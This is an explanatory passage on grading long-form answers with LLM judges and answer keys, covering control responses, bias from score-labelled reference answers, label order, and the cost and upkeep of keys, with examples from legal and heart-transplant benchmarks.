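Testing with control responses takes less work because their grades are known in advance. The benchmark by Zubaer and colleagues contains 81 cases, each with a reference solution of about 7,000 words. Three models judged essays from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the team converted the median to a score out of 100. The team also submitted three control responses for each case. The case's own reference solution scored 100 every time. The solution to another case and a restatement of the facts both scored 0.

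These results rule out some serious faults, such as simply rewarding polished legal prose, since the solution to the wrong case was polished too. But Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that the controls test only the ends of the scale, and that a judge with the right solution in its prompt needs no legal judgement to spot an answer to the wrong case.

Most real essays fall between those ends, where the judges differed more. The three judges' average scores across 32 models were 24.8, 28.4 and 33.4. For essays by Claude Opus 5, the best-scoring model, their averages ranged from 70.1 to 90.5. When Claude Opus 5 graded 21 essays, it ranked them much as the judges had, but its scores rose by only 0.56 points for every one-point rise in the judges' median. It agreed with them about weak essays and was harsher on the better ones, mainly because of invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions.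 No human has graded these essays, so it isn't certain that the harsher grades are right.

With a claim-based key, you can easily make controls for the middle of the scale by altering the reference. The first three controls in this table follow the ones in *GPBAM*, and the others test particular instructions in the heart transplant prompt.

| Control response | Date | Hospital | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
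| The reference answer | full | full | full |
| The reference answer to an unrelated question | absent | absent | absent |
| The question, restated | absent | absent | absent |
| The reference without the surgeon | full | full | absent |
| The reference with "a hospital in Cape Town" | full | partial | full |
| The reference with "Barnard or Shumway" | full | full | absent |
| The reference with Shumway as the surgeon | full | full | contradicted |
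| "Let's work through this step by step." | absent | absent | absent |

Running these controls for every question also tests the key. If the judge doesn't give the reference full marks, a claim in the key may contain something the reference doesn't state. If a restatement of the question earns credit, the question may give away part of the answer. In training, the policy's own responses still need regular checks.

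### References with a score attached

Some grading prompts keep a numerical scale and show the judge a reference answer labelled with a score. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) became interested in this while testing a financial assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses.

They then tested five judges on 4,781 responses that people had scored from 1 to 5. The two datasets included reference answers worth 5 points. For the lower scores, one of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and the other checked that each one fitted the description of its score.

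A reference worth 1 to 4 points pulled the judges' scores towards its own score, most noticeably for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models. For example, these judges gave more 3s when the reference was worth 3 points. A reference worth 5 points didn't distort the scores this way and produced some of the closest agreement with the human scores.

Even the full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores compared with a prompt without a reference, depending on the judge and dataset. Many of those changes were presumably improvements, since agreement with people was generally better. But a developer who adds references partway through a project can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

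In this experiment, either the score attached to the reference or the quality of its writing could have caused the pull, because a reference worth 2 points was also a worse piece of writing than one worth 5. Showing the judge the same reference with different scores attached would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues recommend using only a full-mark reference, which is sensible whatever the cause.

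Even without a reference, the order of the score descriptions can affect the grades. Listing them from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one dataset and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Labeling each claim instead of giving a number avoids the problem of a scored reference. The order of the labels may still matter, so it is worth regrading a sample with the four labels in reverse.

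### What the key and the judge cost

Writing the key usually takes more expert time than any other step. At the pace of NIST's assessors, writing keys for 200 questions would take about 500 hours from scratch, or 200 hours if a machine drafted the nuggets first. A key with three short claims should take much less time, but someone still has to check the facts and decide how precise each answer must be.

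Writing a key saves expert time only if enough responses need grading. A key takes 2.5 hours to write from scratch. If an expert would take ten minutes to grade one long response by hand, they could grade 15 in that time, so the key saves time from the sixteenth response onwards. A benchmark that tests 32 models has more than enough responses to justify a key, but a company that wants to compare two models once may not.

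Sometimes experts have already written the answers for another purpose. *Beyond Case Law* took 876 questions and answers from a public website where South Korea's fire agency responds to enquiries, and Zubaer and colleagues used solutions from a university's exam preparation course. This saves a lot of work, but answers written to help the public or teach students may leave out what a judge needs, such as which details are essential.

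The number of judge calls depends on how the prompt groups the claims. The heart transplant prompt needs one call per response, or three if each claim gets its own call. Separate calls stop one label from influencing another, but each call has to include the response again. AutoNuggetizer needs two calls for a list of 20 nuggets.

With a long answer key, the cost of grading depends more on the amount of text than on the number of calls. In *GPBAM*, 32 models each wrote one essay for each of 81 cases, and three judges graded every essay, which makes 7,776 calls. The facts and reference solution for a case average about 15,500 tokens together, so the judges' input came to roughly 120 million tokens, not counting the essays. A short list of claims would cost much less to send, though it would lose some of the reasoning in the solution.

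Keys also need upkeep, and how much depends on the subject. The date of the first heart transplant won't change, but laws do. In 2022, South Korea split its national fire safety code into two new codes, and search engines often still rank the outdated pages first. The researchers' collection contains laws as they stood on 30 April 2025, so an answer that correctly reflects a later change can look wrong. Every key about a changeable fact should carry a date and a source. Storing the judge's labels for each claim also helps, because a correction to one claim then requires regrading only that claim.

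Zubaer and colleagues don't publish their cases and solutions, partly because of copyright and partly to keep them out of training data. That protects the benchmark, but other researchers can't check the reference solutions for mistakes or reproduce the essay scores.
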